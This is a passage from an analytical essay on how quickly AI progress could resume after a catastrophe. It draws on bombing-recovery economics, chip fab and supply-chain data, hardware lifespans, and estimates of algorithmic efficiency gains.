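None of these cases shows what happens when a disaster destroys the inputs themselves. The best evidence on that comes from economists' studies of the bombing of Germany and Japan.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings at German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, mostly because they were Jewish or because of their politics, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. Losses varied widely between departments, for reasons that had little to do with how well their research was going, so Waldinger could treat both kinds of loss almost as experiments.

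Waldinger estimates that losing 10% of its scientific staff lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies) in the short run, and that the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not persist. Losing star scientists reduced output the most.

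This suggests that a pandemic that killed AI researchers could do more lasting harm than a war that destroyed data centres. But equipment would probably matter much more in AI than the four-to-one ratio implies, because training a large model takes thousands of chips, while a mathematician in the 1930s could manage with paper and a blackboard.

*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studied about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding any with human casualties. It matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% less on average, and their output showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

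Scientists suffered lasting setbacks from losing things they had made for their own research. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for example, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy did worse for two years at most. Those with very old laboratories became more productive after losing such equipment, presumably because the replacements were better. AI developers could gain a little in the same way if new chips replaced old ones, but the stock of chips is growing so fast that most of those lost would be fairly new.

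Chips are mostly equipment that developers can buy, which should make recovery easier as long as somebody is selling them. The scientists in these studies could always find a working manufacturer, but AI developers might wait years for new chips if the fabs were gone.

Cities recovered from bombing even more completely than university departments did. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tracked the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. American bombers attacked 66 of them, destroying almost half of their buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity. About 80% of the 303 cities escaped almost untouched and served as a comparison group.

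The study tested whether the Japanese cities that shrank most during the war grew fastest afterwards. Because cities can shrink for many reasons, it used only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. A result of 0 would mean that the damage was permanent, and −1 that a city had fully recovered relative to other cities. The result for 1960 was −1.05, or −0.76 after adjusting for each city's prewar growth. By 1965 the adjusted result was −1.03. The typical bombed city had therefore returned to its old place among Japanese cities within 20 years.

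Reconstruction money explains little of this. In the four worst-hit cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations rose by 55–96%. The number of survivors explains more. In the cities with casualties, only about 1% of residents died on average, and many of the others had fled and could return. Hiroshima is harder to explain this way, because the atomic bomb immediately killed about 21% of its people and it still returned to its pre-war growth trend, a little later than other cities. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that Hiroshima's destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years, and that the measured advantages of its location do not explain why. People may have gone back because they expected others to.

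Population is an imperfect stand-in for industry, but Davis and Weinstein's *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* found much the same for manufacturing. In data on 114 cities and eight industries, a bombed city typically regained its share of manufacturing, and even the particular industries it had before.

All these figures are shares of a national total. If every city had permanently lost half its people, the shares would not have changed, so the studies cannot show whether Japan as a whole returned to its old path. The bombed cities could also draw people and goods from places that had not been bombed. If the world lost all its advanced fabs, it would have no undamaged ones to draw on.

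### Catching up without overshooting

Economic theory explains why a country that loses buildings and machines but keeps its people and knowledge can grow unusually fast for a while. In the economist Robert Solow's growth model, a common version of the formula is:

output = capital^(1/3) × (labour × knowledge)^(2/3)

Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and 5% of its capital wears out each year. To keep growing at that rate, it must invest 8% of the value of its capital annually. A war then destroys half the capital but kills nobody. Output falls by only 21%, because the workers keep their knowledge and make more use of each remaining machine. If people save the same share of their income, investment now equals 12.7% of the remaining capital. Since 5% still wears out, capital grows by 7.7% a year and output by about 4.6%.

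This extra growth fades as the economy rebuilds. Once capital returns to its old path, output does too, and growth is back to 3%. Rebuilding cannot push the economy above that path, because the path depends on labour, knowledge and saving, which the war did not change.

A country can do better if it also acquires new knowledge. Japan and West Germany grew very fast in the decades after the war, but they were adopting foreign technology as well as replacing what they had lost, so rebuilding alone does not explain their growth. In AI, the equivalent would be better algorithms found during the stall. Together with rebuilt chips, these could produce a restart jump. But the new algorithms would take developers past the old trend only if researchers had found them faster than they would have without the catastrophe, which seems unlikely.

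Compute could catch up much faster than ordinary capital if the fabs survived. Suppose a war destroys a stock of 300 units that would have tripled every year, but the fabs keep delivering on schedule. Developers have 600 units after one year instead of 900, 2,400 after two years instead of 2,700, and 7,800 after three years instead of 8,100. Their compute stays below what it would have been without the war, but reaches 96% of that level within three years.

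### Neural networks before 2012

AI itself may have had an overhang. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had neural networks, which learn by adjusting many connections between simple units, and an efficient way to train them. These are the main ingredients of modern image recognition. Yann LeCun and colleagues used such networks to read handwritten digits. But large networks needed more computing power and labelled examples than most researchers had, and by the early 2000s most computer vision specialists preferred other methods.

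Meanwhile, computer gamers were paying for better graphics chips. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which neural networks also need. In 2007, Nvidia released software that made the chips much easier to use for other work. Two years later, researchers released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large neural network for about a week on two gaming chips and entered it in the annual ImageNet contest. The winning error rate had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011. Their network cut it to about 16%. Other researchers quickly switched to neural networks, and the winning rate was below 7% by 2014.

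This looks more like an overhang than anything in Heninger's survey. Hardware had improved for other customers, an old method had gone largely unused at scale, and progress was sudden when somebody combined them. But no outside event had stopped AI research, and computer vision had kept improving by other means. The photographs and some of the winning network's techniques were also new. Heninger would probably attribute the delay to the technology itself, like the one in optical fibre.

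It still shows that a small team can use neglected hardware very quickly. But the opportunity would probably be smaller after a pandemic that left chips idle. In 2012, two off-the-shelf chips were enough to beat every rival, and developers could then move to thousands of chips without waiting for new fabs. Today's developers already train on huge numbers of chips, so they would need many idle ones just to repeat their last big run.

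## Industrial data: how fast chips and fabs could be replaced

After a catastrophe, developers could repeat their last big training run only if enough chips had survived or somebody could make new ones. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because a chip can take three to six months to get from the seller into a working data centre. These totals are rough, since most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

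Growth was fastest in 2023, when the computing power added each quarter rose about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. It has slowed since, but in November 2026 Epoch AI found that total capacity had still grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, about 62% of capacity is less than a year old. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google tensor processing units equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025.

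Most AI chips are on a different continent from the factories that make them. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A war confined to East Asia could therefore stop the supply of new AI chips while leaving most of the world's existing ones running.

### Losing the chips or losing the fabs

In the table below, the stock is 100 units on the day of the war. Without the war, it would have kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The last column assumes 9% of the surviving chips fail each year. The other columns ignore failures, which make little difference when most chips are new.

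| Years after the war | No war | All chips lost, fabs intact | All fabs lost, chips intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 260 | 160 | 91 |
| 2 | 676 | 576 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,758 | 1,658 | 75 |
| 4 | 4,570 | 4,470 | 69 |

For about the first eight months, a world that had lost only its fabs would have more compute than one that had lost only its chips. After that it would have less, and by the fourth year the world that still had its fabs would have about 65 times as much.

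This result depends on fast growth. If the stock were growing by only 20% a year, intact fabs would need about three years to make as many chips as would have survived in the other case. Growth may well slow. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP, and sees no guarantee that it will keep rising fast after that. But even if the fabs only kept producing at their last year's rate, they would replace the entire stock in just over a year and a half.

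The new chips would also need buildings and power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips normally takes one to two years to build, and a very large power plant two to three. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it had suppliers, workers and electricity available, which might not be the case after a war that had destroyed data centres across several countries.

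### Where the chips come from

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but other companies manufacture them. The table is based on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and other Epoch AI work.

| Stage | Who does it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processors | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips | Mostly Taiwan, with some production in Arizona |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The first two are South Korean, the third American |
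| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| Building extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon | ASML only | The Netherlands |

The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, which accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, so it uses a separate manufacturing chain.

Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest stage of production. Packaging and memory, rather than the supply of processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A country that rebuilt a processor fab after a war might therefore still have no usable AI chips. Losing some stages would also reduce output sooner than losing others. If a disaster closed South Korea's memory plants, shipments of AI chips would fall as soon as stocks of memory ran out. Existing fabs could keep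 working for some time after the destruction of ASML's factory, but nobody could equip new ones.

### Twenty months or fifteen years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives two estimates, 20 months and perhaps 15 years. The first is one report's estimate of how soon other companies would catch up with TSMC, which the post links to without explaining the calculation. The second comes from a 2022 discussion among semiconductor policy specialists and predicts how long world microprocessor production would stay at early-2000s levels if Taiwan's whole semiconductor industry shut down.

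They also measure different things. Samsung or Intel might catch up with TSMC fairly soon, in the sense of being able to make a chip as good as TSMC's, but replacing TSMC's output means making millions of such chips, which takes many more factories. A rival could match TSMC's quality after 20 months and still supply only a small part of what AI developers had been buying.

Few companies could try to replace an advanced fab. Gwern notes in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the weak points of chipmaking, that 20 manufacturers could produce an older generation of chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could produce the 22- and 20-nanometre generation. Each new generation of fab has cost far more than the one before, and by 2017 estimates for TSMC's next fab had reached $20 billion.

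The wait for chipmaking machines explains part of the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI puts the delivery time for advanced equipment at 12 to 18 months. Including installation and raising the share of chips that work, a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, close to the 20-month estimate. A new fab takes four to five years, including permits. These are peacetime figures. Yadav and Reason, who examined how Taiwan might keep its fabs out of China's hands, cite an estimate that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines. If a war destroyed those, every company and government trying to replace them would have to order from the same ASML factory in the Netherlands.

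The 15-year prediction also assumes the loss of Taiwan's suppliers. Fabs elsewhere, including Samsung's and Intel's, depend on materials and parts from Taiwan, and some would at first have to cut production instead of expanding it. Many of the suppliers are near TSMC's fabs around the city of Hsinchu, so one missile attack could hit both.

The engineers may matter most, because much of what they know about getting a high share of working chips from a difficult process exists only in their heads. Yadav and Reason think the most advanced machines might not run properly for even a day without skilled people watching them. TSMC has about 73,000 employees, too many to evacuate during an invasion, but moving a small group with rare skills to Japan or South Korea might be possible if Taiwan held out long enough. They could help the host country rebuild faster. But if Taiwan won the war, some of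 them might have settled abroad and not want to return.

Fifteen years is probably too long an estimate for AI chips. The prediction covers all microprocessors, and TSMC also makes chips for smartphones and many other products. After a war, surviving fabs could give up much of that work to make AI chips for the highest bidders, so the supply of AI chips could recover years before the supply of phones. Twenty months is probably only long enough for upgraded fabs to produce their first useful output. If ASML and many of Taiwan's engineers survived, Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years seems a better guide to when production could resume at close to its old scale.

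Developers could also fall back on older chips. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on chips from older fabs might cost up to 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest ones. A private company couldn't afford that, but a government that badly wanted the model perhaps could.

### What Arizona adds

TSMC has shown since 2022 that it can make advanced chips outside Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona is producing chips, a second will open sooner than planned, and a new plant in Japan will make more advanced chips than TSMC first intended, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). Epoch AI puts construction time in Arizona at about three years.

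High costs don't seem to be a lasting obstacle. G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights, quoted by TechPowerUp, estimates that processing a wafer (the silicon disc that chips are cut from) costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. Equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost and is much the same everywhere. Hutcheson attributes the higher early costs to building in an unfamiliar place with a new and sometimes unskilled workforce.

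TSMC's plans for Arizona have since grown to $165 billion. TechPowerUp reports that the latest expansion adds three fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The packaging plants would be especially useful in a disruption, because without them a fab in Arizona would depend on others to finish its AI chips.

The case for a 15-year recovery was made before the Arizona fab had produced anything, and these plants weaken it. But TSMC built them while its Taiwanese engineers could fly over to solve problems and its Taiwanese suppliers could ship whatever was missing. A company trying to copy the Arizona fab after a war might not have that help. The plants will be most useful for recovery if they have trained enough local staff before a war begins.

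### How long the surviving chips would last

In normal times, companies stop using chips mainly because better ones arrive. Developers have used a typical leading chip to train the largest models for 3.9 years after its release, according to Epoch AI. Gil Luria, a financial analyst quoted in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, warns that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more with each watt, which pushes down the price of AI services until an older chip that still works earns less than its electricity and cooling cost.

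Without newer chips to push prices down, owners would keep their old ones running for as long as the hardware worked and they had electricity.

How long the hardware would work is uncertain. The most pessimistic estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, comes from an unnamed specialist at Google's parent company, who expected heavily used chips to last one or two years, or three at most. Other evidence suggests longer lifespans. Google still runs chips that are at least seven years old, according to analysts quoted by Fortune (2025). Goedecke, a software engineer, looked at records from an older computing centre and found that in the best-cooled group of machines, more than 95% of the graphics chips still worked after three years. After six years, the share was above 90% for chips near the bottom of the cabinet and above 60% for those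 at the top.

Newer chips use more power and may wear out faster. Gulf News reports that Meta found an annual failure rate of 9% while working on its Llama model. At that rate, 83% of chips would still work after two years, 62% after five and 47% after eight. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at three to six years when owners can replace them.

Some effects of a stall would raise these rates and others would lower them. Meta could order spare parts, but after the loss of the fabs, one broken power supply or network card might put several working chips out of use. Technicians would have to take parts from dead machines, which would be plentiful, since a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 25 a day at Meta's rate. Operators could also run their chips more slowly to keep them cool, which would reduce computing power each month but leave more of it in later years.

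Better software could make up for many of the failures. Analysts quoted by Fortune estimate that software has made Nvidia's A100 chip two to three times as fast as at its launch five years earlier. If engineers doubled the speed of the surviving chips in the same way over five years, the 62% still working would do about 25% more computing than the whole stock did before the war.

A modest supply of new chips would also help. If 9% of chips failed each year, surviving fabs would need to make about 15% of what the industry made in the last year before the war to keep the stock from shrinking. Huawei's 6% share would fall well short, even if it sold to everyone. Fabs in Arizona might make up the difference if they could get memory and packaging.

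### Fires, floods and power cuts

Chipmakers have never lost a whole country's fabs, but smaller accidents give some idea of how production recovers. Gwern collected several that affected makers of memory chips and hard drives.

| Event | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan, July 1993 | The source of at least 60% of a resin used in memory chips | Other resins identified within a week; plant repaired after more than four months; chip shortage until the end of 1995 |
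| Voltage drop of 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba fab, December 2010 | About 7.5% of world flash memory output for the quarter | Fab back to full operation in two days |
| Floods in Thailand, October 2011 | The centre of an industry making a quarter of the world's hard drives | Shipments back to normal by September 2012; one large buyer's costs back to normal by September 2013 |
| 13-minute power cut at a Toshiba and Western Digital fab, June 2019 | About 16% of world flash memory output for the quarter | – |

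The power cuts show that even a small disruption can ruin chips in the middle of production. They also show that an undamaged fab can restart within days, which is encouraging for recovery after a pandemic or a short blockade.

The fire had large effects for its size. Within about four weeks, the average price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte, partly because speculators were buying up chips. Large companies with long-term contracts paid much less. But a shortage was developing before the fire, and one industry analyst attributes how long the shortage lasted to other causes.

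The Thai floods are the best test of whether an industry catches up after a disaster. Engineers could keep improving hard drives while the factories were under water, so an overhang was possible. Gwern looked for unusually fast price falls after production resumed and found no sign of them. Before the floods, the price of storage had been halving about every year. Gwern predicted that it would resume falling at that pace from the higher post-flood price, without any catching up. At that pace, a dollar would have bought about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33.

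Hard drives therefore didn't even return to their old pace of improvement, but the floods were probably not the only reason. Mergers had left only three manufacturers, which reduced competition, and people were buying tablets instead of desktop computers. AI developers still want more chips than manufacturers can make, and such demand would give manufacturers a stronger reason to expand after a disaster. Even so, the case shows that improved designs don't guarantee a burst of progress once factories reopen.

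### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined the consequences in April, a day after the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire. The closure had cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan and South Korea get 30–40% of their electricity from gas.

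Epoch AI nevertheless thought the war was unlikely to interrupt chipmaking, because electricity is a tiny part of the cost of making chips. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but at average industrial prices that electricity would have cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of TSMC's revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. If Taiwan had to ration electricity, it would probably cut off other businesses first.

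The same reasoning applies to helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, but chipmakers can afford to outbid most other users, and South Korea claimed to have enough to last until June. Data centres already running were fairly safe too, because a year's electricity for one H100 costs about $1,000 in the United States, while renting out the chip brings in more than $15,000.

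Later figures fit this forecast. Broadcom's shipments of computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the world's AI capacity kept growing quickly. But some gas and helium were still for sale during this shortage. During a blockade of Taiwan, TSMC might be unable to buy them at any price.

During the war, Iran also attacked Oracle and Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf states, disrupting Amazon's services. These were not AI data centres, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site of more than a gigawatt being built for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, so losing all of those would erase less than a few months of normal growth in the world's stock. It worries more about funding, because Gulf investors had reportedly promised around $300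 billion for AI and might need the money at home.

### A burst or a ramp

If a war destroyed all the fabs, new computing power would probably arrive gradually. Suppose the first new fabs open after five years, when failures have reduced the stock from 100 units to 62. In the last year before the war, the industry had also added about 62 units. If the new fabs produce a quarter of that output in their first year, half in their second and all of it in their third, the stock grows to 72, then 96, then 149. It would pass the pre-war total only in the eighth year after the war. This growth rate is a guess, but Arizona and the 2022 discussion both suggest that inexperienced staff would need time to get good results.

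Newer designs could make the increase more abrupt. If the new chips were three times as powerful as the old ones, the stock would jump from 62 to 103 in the first year and reach 354 by the third. Chip performance normally takes a little over two years to triple, and the gains tend to come in spurts. According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Nvidia only recently began shipping its next generation, Rubin, so a war now would leave behind a finished design much better than most of the chips in use.

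But a new fab with inexperienced staff might be unable to make the best existing design, let alone a better one. Chip designers would also run short of easy improvements without working fabs. Packing more transistors into the same space requires new manufacturing methods. Past gains also came from calculating with less precise numbers, but developers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, so most of those gains have been used up.

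Recovery could be much quicker after a pandemic or short blockade that left the fabs undamaged. If staff and supplies returned, the fabs could go back to adding about 62 units a year to a stock of around 100. This would be no faster than growth just before the stall, though it would look fast after a period with no new chips.

Stored chips could replace lost ones even faster. At the end of 2025, companies had probably bought 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that were not yet running, equal to between a quarter and two-thirds of the number that were running. Chips in warehouses might survive an attack on data centres, and their owners could install them within months if they found buildings and power.

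The largest burst would probably follow a war that destroyed data centres but spared the fabs. If the fabs kept up their pre-war output during the two years it took to replace the data centres, about 123 units would be waiting, more than the entire pre-war stock. These would come into use in steps as each data centre opened. Private companies might cancel their orders after a few months rather than keep paying for chips they couldn't yet use, so a government would probably have to buy a stockpile that large.

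## Experiments on algorithms: what new methods gain on limited hardware

After the loss of the fabs, developers would have a slowly shrinking stock of chips, so a jump in capabilities after a restart would have to come mainly from better methods. Researchers would have to keep finding such methods while chips were scarce, and the methods would have to work on the chips that were left. Either condition could fail on its own: researchers might think of methods that help only on machines they no longer have, or they might have enough chips to run a much better method but too few to spare for the experiments needed to discover it.

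### How fast methods improve

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. AI tests usually become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relationship:

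capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's improvement with compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, which is about six times.

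The estimate of k is based on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold annual gain and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

If efficiency does improve sixfold a year, a developer whose compute never grew would still gain about 0.3 points of capability a year from better methods, a little over half of the 0.55 points a year that the best models have gained. In the two-year war example, where 80 of 100 units of compute survived, efficiency would grow 36-fold at this rate, and the first big run would have 29 times the effective compute of the prewar record. But this assumes that research continues through the war as fast as it did when compute was growing.

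### Why the estimates differ

An earlier study by Ho and others, covering 2012 to 2023, found only a threefold annual gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Scher looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, so the estimate describes how quickly developers can match what somebody has already done.

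Matching an old model is often much easier than beating it, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the older language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. After a catastrophe, distillation could help survivors make versions of their existing models that need less compute, but it would help much less with surpassing the best of those models. Scher's estimate is therefore a poor guide to the size of a restart jump.

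The estimates are also statistically uncertain. Epoch AI points out that most of them assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell whether compute or methods made their models better. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that correcting for this could reduce one estimate of the growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value. Epoch AI's own best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

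Much of this progress may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from each year between 2019 and 2025. They looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. With a fixed budget of 10^19 operations, switching to the newer data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching to the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

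Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the first run after the two-year war would have 2.8 times the effective compute of the old record, rather than 29 times. Patel and Han used public methods, relatively easy tests and very little compute, so companies with secret methods have probably done better. But theirs is the only one of these rates that comes from a constant budget.

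| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data on a small fixed budget, 2019–2025 | About 1.9-fold |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold |
| Scher | Matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

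Progress in data might survive a catastrophe fairly well, since a cleaned-up collection of text is just a file. Making new collections is harder. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) notes that the training-data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each took in around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers. After a war, those developers might be unable to pay for such work. Some of the best data are also generated by large models, which run on the same scarce chips.

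### What the companies reported in late 2026

Evidence that methods can advance without ever larger training runs became stronger in December 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that better algorithms were behind a large part of the recent growth in capabilities, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was usually less than outsiders had estimated.

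backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. A reply to that post argues that the largest Claude models probably still used more.

If outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train the newest models in particular, they have also underestimated how fast methods improve. But these limits applied to single training runs. Anthropic's researchers could also run experiments on a large and growing number of chips, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that lost most of its chips would also lose most of its capacity to run such experiments.

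Progress may also have sped up. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's code, measured after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Bigger training runs, better data and better methods can all reduce the error, so the curve alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration would continue without new chips.

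### Methods that need scale

All the rates above treat a gain as the same in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured combined saving was only 7.9-fold.

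The researchers then trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes. LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, were the leading design for language until transformers replaced them after 2017. For each design, they fitted a curve relating compute to error:

- transformer: error above the minimum = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error above the minimum = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

The minimum is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict every word. The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage grows too. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. But error fell at almost the same rate for a modern transformer and one without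 the main improvements made since 2017, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at any size.

At 2023 compute levels, the extended curves give a total gain of about 3,360-fold since LSTMs. This is the product of a factor of 352 from transformers, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text (Chinchilla scaling), and 2.6 from everything else. For training runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

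So two ideas that work best in large runs account for most of the progress, and developers got much of the benefit just by making their runs larger. If compute had stopped growing, that part of the progress would have stopped too, even if every researcher had kept working.

The extrapolation is long, though, extending to runs about 100,000 times as large as the biggest LSTM run in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI also objects that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than methods that depend on scale would.

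Earlier experiments by a group at the University of Chicago support the same conclusion as Gundlach's. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2. Together, three improvements that help at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The group estimated from earlier research that the transformer reduced the compute needed 10- to 50-fold in large models, and that methods that depend on scale had supplied perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

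### How much of a stored idea would work after a catastrophe

Suppose that researchers discover a method just before a war, and that it depends on scale as strongly as the transformer did. The two fitted curves imply that its advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the compute used to train it. If the method would have been worth 100-fold in the largest run possible before the war, it would be worth this much in smaller ones:

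| Compute left for the largest run | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100-fold |
| 62%, after five years of chip failures | 83-fold |
| 10% | 41-fold |
| 0.1% | 7-fold |

If the fabs were lost but the chips survived, most of the new method's benefit would still be available. If nearly all the data centres were lost, much of the benefit would be unavailable until the chips were replaced. A developer who went from 0.1% back to 100% of the old compute would have 1,000 times as much physical compute but about 14,600 times as much effective compute, because the new method's advantage grows with compute. This would make catch-up growth steeper, but it would not necessarily cause a jump at the restart, when compute was still low.

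Some methods are useful only in models above a certain size. Josephson mentions multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that researchers tested in 2019 on models too small to be short of memory. Its value became clear only when models grew. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason at length would not have helped GPT-2, although it later became very important. An idea of this kind might go unused throughout a long chip shortage. If it needed training runs larger than any before the war, it would go unused until the new fabs had more than replaced what was lost.

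Over a stall of a year or two, the effect on the rate of progress is probably smaller than Gundlach's total suggests, because companies compare new methods with last year's rather than with LSTMs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. To match the newer model, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations, so the new methods seem to save roughly a factor of three. But with the 2025 budget, the new methods would have saved a factor of 2.5.

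Davidson was writing about AI systems that improve themselves on a fixed number of chips, but the calculation applies equally to a stall. It suggests that freezing compute modestly reduces each year's measured gain. Davidson asks companies to publish the real figures, because outsiders cannot check whether the gain falls from 3 to 2.5 or to 1.2.

### A race on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a good test of whether ideas can accumulate without huge machines. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts a sample of web text to a set accuracy. Everyone uses a single machine with eight H100 chips, and the fastest time wins.

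The starting point in May 2024 was a well-known program that took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes, fifteen times faster on the same hardware. The winning program also needed less than a tenth as much text. A three-minute run costs about a dollar in rented computing time, so many small groups could keep running contests like this after a catastrophe.

But progress slowed sharply. In September 2025 the record was still about two and a half minutes, only 1.2 times as fast as in January. Some of the early gains had come from adding methods that other researchers already used, which can be done only once. Others came from fitting the program more closely to the H100 and might be worth little on whatever chips survived.

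The contest's best-known invention is Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. With changes to keep training stable, it eventually worked on very large models, and the Chinese company Moonshot used a version to train one with a trillion parameters. But a careful comparison by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues in 2025 found that its advantage shrank as models grew. The best methods of this type were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

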